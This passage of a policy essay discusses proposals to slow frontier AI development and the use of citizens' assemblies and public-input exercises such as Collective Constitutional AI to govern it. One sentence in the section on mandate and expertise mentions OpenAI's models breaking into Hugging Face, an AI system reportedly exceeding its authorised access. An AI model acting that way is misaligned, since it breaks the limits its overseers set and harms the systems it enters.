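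Some of the signatories' principles concern future systems, such as a prohibition on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe. Others concern harms with known victims, such as a requirement to test chatbots for increased suicidal thoughts before release. One principle, that AI companies must not have undue influence over the rules that govern them, restates Gebru's complaint.

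| Demand | Amodei's November principles | Moratorium statement | Pro-Human AI Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on self-improvement | A speed limit | A ban if it could outrun control | A ban on autonomous self-improvement |
| A halt to development | No | All frontier AI | Superintelligence only |
| Company liability | Not among the five | Civil and criminal | Civil, and criminal for some executives |

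These groups agree on testing even though they strongly dislike one another. They disagree mostly about who should pay when something goes wrong and whether work should continue in the meantime.

In a poll published with the Declaration, 80% of 1,004 likely voters chose human control with strong oversight, and 10% chose fast, lightly regulated development. The choice was rather one-sided, because few people will say they do not want humans in charge. The finding that 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proves it safe is more informative, though respondents did not have to weigh a prohibition against lost medical benefits or a Chinese lead.

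Two days after Amodei's September essay, the UN's human rights chief called for urgent action and red lines, meaning limits that no company or government may cross. Red lines can cover present abuses as easily as future capabilities, and unlike a moratorium, they allow other development to continue. Ten days later, during the UN General Assembly, a group of AI governance organisations urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI). CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) also lists the manipulation of children and systematic human rights violations among the crises that governments must prevent.

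These documents do not divide neatly into one camp concerned with present harms and another concerned with future dangers. But a list can easily include everyone's concerns. Such a coalition is harder to keep together when a legislature has time for only one bill and the coalition's members have to decide which demands to drop.

### Who has been heard on the slowdown

The Declaration came out of private meetings. About 90 political, community and thought leaders attended the last one, at a New Orleans hotel in January, according to i-SCOOP. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the research arm of America's largest union federation, joined the coalition and supported "the spirit" of the principles, but published its own supplement to add its members' main concerns. The institute wanted the debate to center on work, stronger collective bargaining, and a permanent voice for workers in AI research and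 development.

Executives have had the easiest access to Congress. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used for advanced AI, briefed two House committees in private at the start of December and was then due to appear in public before the Senate Banking Committee. Parekh describes Huang and Amodei as having been on opposite sides all year over China and open source AI, so Congress has at least heard disagreement within the industry. But executives who are heard do not always get their way. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have met "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

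People worried about extinction have also had some access to politicians. In spring, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI that included Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Bender and colleagues mocked the event, but it shows that politicians now hear this concern from campaigners as well as companies.

The companies' ideas have made some progress at the White House. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. The main outsiders with a role inside the companies are the evaluators, who are technical specialists. They can check whether a model behaves as its developer intended, but they have no mandate to decide how much risk the public should run in exchange for faster progress.

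The July signatories are workers whose jobs may be among the first that AI research automates, but they are also unusually well placed, and include chief scientists and founders. It is much harder to find an occasion when Congress, the White House or an AI company asked other affected groups specifically about the slowdown. These groups include young people looking for entry-level jobs, data labellers, people living near data centres, and patients waiting for treatments. They would not all agree. Patients might want companies to speed up, and the building trades might object to losing construction work.

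This is partly for practical reasons, since only the companies can say how they use AI to build AI, and a slowdown cannot work without their cooperation. That is a reason to consult them on how to slow down, but not on whether the benefits justify the danger. The moratorium's supporters object that a handful of companies should not determine "what level of danger the public should accept", and that objection holds even for someone who would accept a good deal of it.

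Amodei agrees that society must have a say in how people use AI, and counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down. His three steps and five principles do not include a body for this deliberation. One proposal is a global citizens' assembly chosen by lot. A simpler start would be for congressional committees to call different witnesses. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and the new committee chairs could call a data labeller, a patient group and a union to testify alongside Amodei and Huang, and ask them all what they would give up for an extra year.

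## Citizens' assemblies and public-input exercises on AI

A *citizens' assembly* could hold the public deliberation Amodei wants. Its members are chosen by lottery to resemble a population, and they hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* gives the basic case for using one, which is that AI affects everybody, but not everybody can take part in every decision, and a lottery lets people take turns.

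### How the lottery works

Organisers usually draw members in two stages, as the Sortition Foundation did for a citizens' panel described in an evaluation for the Scottish Parliament (2023). They first invite a large random sample, often by post. A computer then draws the members from the volunteers, subject to quotas for characteristics such as age, sex, region and education. For Climate Assembly UK, which committees of the British parliament set up in 2019, organisers wrote to 30,000 households, received 1,748 replies and chose 110 people.

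Only about one household in seventeen replied, and people with free weekends and an interest in politics were probably more likely to do so. Quotas for age and education cannot fully correct for that. The climate assembly therefore added a quota for how worried people were about climate change. An assembly on AI could add one for attitudes to AI, so that enthusiasts and opponents do not take most of the seats.

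### When the affected group is 1% of the population

A lottery can easily miss a small group. Suppose 1% of people have had a benefit stopped because of a risk score. A randomly drawn panel of 100 would have about a 37% chance of including none of them (0.99¹⁰⁰), a 37% chance of including exactly one, and a 26% chance of including two or more. The panel would need about 300 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

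Organisers have several ways to improve on this:

| Method | Members from the group | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | None 37% of the time | The group may have no voice |
| Proportional quota | 1 of 100 | One person has to speak for everyone in the group |
| Oversampling | For example, 10 of 100 | The panel no longer matches the population |
| Reserved seats | For example, 10 extra seats filled by the group's organisations | Advocates may differ from the people they speak for |

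Oversampling can change the result of a vote. Suppose all ten members of the group support a proposal, along with 42 of the other 90, so it passes by 52 votes to 48. To restore the population's proportions, the organisers would count each member of the group as 0.1 of a vote and everyone else as 1.1. Support then falls to 47.2% (1 + 46.2 votes out of 100), and the proposal fails. The organisers could use these weights for the final vote and still let all ten speak in the discussions, where a single member of the group might be ignored or feel too exposed to talk about losing a benefit.

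Another option is to draw the whole panel from the affected group. A city that plans to use welfare software could choose panel members by lottery from its benefit recipients, which would reach people who would never join a body like Amsterdam's Participation Council. But this would exclude residents who pay for the benefits and don't receive them, so the panel could not claim to represent the city.

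All these methods except the random draw require organisers to know who belongs to the group. Most people under investigation in Rotterdam did not know that software had scored them, so they could not have identified themselves. The authority that ran the software would have to supply a list of them.

### The race as a problem of trust

Eleven days after Amodei's September essay, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, published the most ambitious proposal for an assembly on AI. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) describes two linked races, one between companies and one between Washington and Beijing. American companies and officials cite the second race to argue against binding rules in the first.

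They compare both races to a *stag hunt*, a game theory problem that comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A party of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Each could catch a hare alone, which is a smaller but certain meal. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who expects someone else to leave will go after the hare. In AI, the stag is a pace slow enough to be safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

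Some invented payoffs show how much trust this requires:

| A company's choice | All its rivals slow down | At least one rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 3 |

If *p* is the chance that every rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3. The company should therefore slow down only if *p* is above 75%. With five rivals that each have a 90% chance of keeping their word, *p* is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the company races even though it would rather not. If inspections raised each rival's chance to 97%, *p* would be 86% and the company would slow down.

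Landemore and Tang therefore think the race needs assurance more than it needs a world authority with the power to compel. Assurance requires verification and a witness that all sides believe. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do the verification. But companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so their word would not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

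The argument depends on the payoffs. If racing while everyone else slows down is worth 5 instead of 3, a company does better by racing whatever its rivals do, even if it trusts them to slow down. This is a prisoner's dilemma. President Trump seems to see the contest with China this way. "Whoever wins AI, wins", he told reporters in September (quoted in Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Landemore and Tang would answer that a lead is worth little if it ends in disaster for everyone. That is true if the disaster is likely enough, so both governments would first have to agree about the danger for their proposal to work.

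An assembly's members would also have to rely on inspectors to check a data centre, and the gain in trust would come from who appointed the inspectors and who received their reports. An international agency with inspectors from both countries might provide much of the same gain. The better reason for an assembly is that inspectors have no standing to decide what pace of AI development is acceptable.

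### A faster version, run by the companies

A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had proposed a quicker first stage, an online consultation through ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI, which each have around a billion monthly users. People would answer questions from AI models about what they want the technology to do and what it should never do, and the models would draft a statement of principles within months. In the second stage, people would discuss the draft with one another online. The third would consist of local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, ending in a global assembly that the United Nations might convene.

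Landemore acknowledges several faults in the first stage. AI models' answers often reflect more extreme values than those of the average person in the 88 countries of the World Values Survey, according to an investigation by *The Economist*, and a company could not easily show how its model turned millions of answers into one text. The participants would also be unrepresentative. Landemore replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations built on them and corrected this. That is little reassurance for a plan based on the assumption that time is short, since the United States took more than 130 years to give women the vote throughout the country.

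The first stage would also consult only the companies' customers. A family living beside the turbines in Southaven could take part only if they used a chatbot, and people who avoid AI because they distrust it would be left out of a consultation on what it should be for.

### Mandate, expertise, cost and enforcement

The public can't vote the members of a citizens' assembly in or out. Supporters reply that the same is true of the people deciding now. Austin (2026) points out in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Sam Altman to choose how many bad things the world should accept in return for AI's benefits. That is a good argument against leaving the choice to Altman, but it does not give an unelected assembly the right to make it. Ireland found a better solution for abortion law. A citizens' assembly worked through the details and recommended a change to the constitution,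 which then received a mandate from voters in a 2018 referendum.

There is no global electorate to consult. Democracy Without Borders, which supports a global assembly, argues that the UN system is often remote from people's daily experience, and a lottery would bring in people diplomats seldom meet. In an assembly of 100 members allocated by population, China would have about 17 seats, the United States 4, and the Netherlands a one-in-five chance of having any. Congress is unlikely to accept limits on American companies from a body that is 96% foreign. The Chinese members might not feel free to contradict their government, which would make the assembly less credible in Washington.

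The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes a different objection, that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on temporary panels and too little on lasting publics. An assembly disbands after it reports, whereas a union or a neighbourhood group such as Memphis Community Against Pollution can still ask a year later what happened to the recommendations. Organisers could reduce this problem by giving such groups a formal role in following up the results.

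Sceptics note that many people hold mistaken views about vaccines and nuclear power, and so might do no better on AI. Unlike poll respondents, however, assembly members get several days of evidence and usually some pay. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies cannot diagnose a technical incident, but can set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency and judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. On this view, an assembly could not have worked out how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but it could have decided beforehand what should make a company stop training.

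Climate Assembly UK cost about £520,000, or nearly £5,000 a member, and was held in one country and one language. A global assembly on AI would also need interpreters, travel or reliable internet, and many more months. The cost would still be trivial compared with that of training a frontier model. Finding a suitable funder is harder, because AI companies are the easiest source of money but the least suitable for an assembly that has to be independent of them.

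Enforcement is the most serious difficulty. Landemore compares a global constitution for AI with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which has gained influence over decades. A country that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or computer chips. That threat would work on most countries but would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. The Trump administration has also been hostile to any slowdown. Austin reports that Trump threatened companies that tried to slow AI development with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power", weeks before the White House had them sign a voluntary safety accord.

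The nearest precedent is the 2021 Global Assembly on climate change, whose members presented a declaration at the COP26 summit that November. They ratified the final text by majority vote on 18 December, a month after the summit ended. A review by the Carnegie Endowment (2023) concluded that institutions will not carry out citizens' proposals without outside pressure, so organisers need allies in the media and social movements as well as in government.

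Public opinion could supply some of that pressure. In the five national polls that Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. An assembly could add more, because a government would find it harder to dismiss a recommendation from people who had heard the case for moving fast and rejected it.

### The People's Panel at Bletchley

While ministers met at Bletchley Park in 2023, Connected by Data, one of the groups behind the open letter to Rishi Sunak, ran a small public-input exercise. It brought together eleven people from across England, chosen by lot to reflect the population's diversity. They spent the week questioning experts, attending the AI Fringe and following news of the summit. A random draw of eleven people has about a 90% chance of missing a group that makes up 1% of the population, and about a 31% chance of missing one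 that makes up 10%.

*People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) reports that the panel's first recommendation was a global governing body for AI that would include citizens. The panel also asked for help for workers whose jobs change and for a continuing national conversation. A few days of evidence thus led ordinary people to propose an international remedy as well as to raise concerns about their own lives, which partly answers the worry that AI governance is too remote for them.

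The panel had no formal route into the summit, and the governments had agreed their declaration before the panel reported. Four months later, the organisers and three members said the panel was still having a "ripple effect" on policy discussions (Connected by Data, 2024), but they did not name a decision it had changed.

### Anthropic's public constitution

In the same year, Anthropic ran an exercise that brought public input closer to an actual decision. The company trains its Claude models to follow a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. Working with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, its researchers let members of the public write an alternative list and trained a model on it. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company. They matched the sample to the population by age,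 sex, income and region, but the company's data did not let them match it by race.

Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, offensive statements and ones that a constitution could not put into effect, which left 275.

The researchers used the votes to sort people into two groups with different opinions, one nearly twice as large as the other, and selected statements by their support in both groups rather than their overall popularity. A statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed multiplied by the share of the second, and it needed about 0.72 to be included. For example, a statement with 95% support in the larger group and 70% in the smaller would score 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665 and be excluded, despite having the support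 of about 86% of all participants.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nevertheless describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That description is fair for small minorities. The scoring protects a large block of people who vote alike, but a minority of 1% in this sample is only ten people. If all ten were in the larger group and rejected a statement, they would lower its support there by about 1.4 percentage points.

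The model trained on the public's list showed less bias than the standard one on all nine social dimensions tested, and did equally well at language and mathematics. Landemore takes this as evidence that public input can improve a model as well as make it more legitimate. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of models, and Huang and colleagues could not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

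Anthropic kept its own list of principles but added one from the public's list, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models in 2024. This is a rare case of a public exercise changing a product, and the change concerned an affected community. But Anthropic chose which principle to adopt. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts.

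### Larger exercises, and what they asked

Other exercises have reached many more people. Most of the figures in this table come from Landemore, who advised OpenAI's programme.

| Exercise | Participants | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Harassment in its virtual reality platform | A trial of online deliberation at scale |
| Meta's forums, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each | How chatbots should treat users, cultures and data | Opinions for Meta to consider |
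| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs, 2023 | 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants | How to collect public views on AI | Prototypes that OpenAI did not expand to match its reach |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | How people use AI and what they hope for | A record of users' hopes |

The Collective Intelligence Project has also run its own series, the Global Dialogues, since 2024, and had completed several rounds by 2026. Each round recruits about 1,000 people online from roughly 70 countries. Participants answer survey questions, write replies in their own words and rate other people's replies. In 2025 they reported more trust in AI chatbots than in the companies that make them. The project publishes its data for developers and governments, but neither has to act on it. Online recruitment also leaves out people without internet access, who can be a large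 part of the population in poorer countries.

The companies kept the final decision in all their exercises. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a scale of "Democracy Levels" for judging how far an organisation has moved towards shared decisions. A company could use such a scale to commit itself in advance, for example by promising to adopt any principle above a certain score or explain publicly why it had not. Without such a promise, an exercise with 81,000 participants gives them no more power over the decision than one with 1,000.

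### The organiser's question

In each case the organiser had settled the most important matter before inviting anyone. Anthropic told its participants that it wanted rules for a chatbot. They could ask for the chatbot to protect marginalised people or free speech, but not for the company to build it more slowly, pay its data labellers more or keep it out of welfare offices. Moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to do so. Removing it was sensible for training a model, but it also hid a demand that participants might have wanted to make of the company.

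Recruitment also narrowed the range of answers. Huang and colleagues screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter would have excluded someone whose job application had been rejected by software if that person had never read about or discussed generative AI.

People worried about catastrophe have the opposite concern, that participants asked an open question will not raise it. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that AI safety would not come up by default in most assemblies outside a few countries. The post compares this to a hypothetical world assembly on climate in the early 1970s deciding that air pollution was urgent and climate change could wait, a verdict governments might have cited for years. The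 prediction may be too pessimistic, since participants in the consultation before the Paris summit raised loss of control without being prompted. The 2021 climate assembly avoided the problem by asking how humanity could address "the climate and ecological crisis", a question that assumed there was a crisis.

No wording of an assembly's question is neutral, but organisers could measure how much the wording affects the results. They could draw two panels from the same pool, give both the same evidence, and ask one what government should do about AI and the other how fast companies should develop it. If both panels put jobs first, the wording matters little. Organisers could also let members set part of the agenda after the first weekend, once members know enough to see what is missing.

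Campaigners are now trying to give such panels a permanent role. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) presented five designs, from public delegates at summits to an independent global assembly. In July 2026, the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for which Connected by Data is interim secretariat, sent the UN recommendations for including citizens in its next Global Dialogue on AI Governance. By September, the campaign was designing a toolkit to help communities hold their own assemblies. A town that has just voted on a data centre could hold an assembly to discuss issues that were not on the ballot.

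### People not yet harmed, and people not yet born

A lottery does well at including people whom AI will harm later. If a future system will put 5% of the population out of work, and nobody can tell which 5%, a random panel of 100 will include five of them on average, and the chance of including none is only 0.6%. But these members do not know who they are, so they cannot speak from experience. They can only imagine what they would want if they lost their jobs, which is roughly what everyone else on the panel has to do.

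People not yet born cannot be drawn by lot for a citizens' assembly, so somebody has to speak for them. In Japan, the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues have tested what happens when ordinary people try this. In their method, *Future Design*, some participants act as an imaginary future generation.

In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo and colleagues (2017) tested whether having someone speak for future generations changes a group's decisions. In their laboratory game, groups of three played one after another. Each group could take a larger sum of money, which left less for later groups, or a smaller, sustainable sum, which didn't. In some groups, one member was assigned to speak for the later players. Of these groups, 60% chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% of groups without such a member.

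The town of Yahaba in northern Japan tried the method on real policy in 2015. *Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations* (Hara et al., 2019) describes how residents drew up plans for the town in 2060. Some groups planned as themselves, while others imagined they were living in 2060 and looked back. The groups planning as themselves concentrated on familiar problems, and the imaginary future residents gave more weight to difficult, long-term projects. Representatives of both kinds of group then negotiated a joint list of measures, more than half of which came from the imaginary future residents.

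So taking on the role changed people's priorities, and the change persisted when they bargained with people who had not taken it on. The evidence is limited, because the game used small sums of money and Yahaba involved a few small groups of residents, who may have tried to give the organisers what they wanted, and because agreeing on a plan is easier than paying for it.

AI would be a harder subject than a town plan, because a resident of Yahaba can reasonably guess that people in 2060 will need water pipes, roads and care in old age, but nobody knows what AI systems will do by then. Speaking for people in 2060 also does not settle how fast AI should be developed. A participant in that role might ask for caution, because a catastrophe could prevent her generation from existing, or for haste, because she would like to inherit cures for cancer and dementia. Her present-day neighbours could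 make both arguments too. She would probably care less about who wins the AI race in 2027, and that might be her most useful contribution to an assembly deciding how long to wait.
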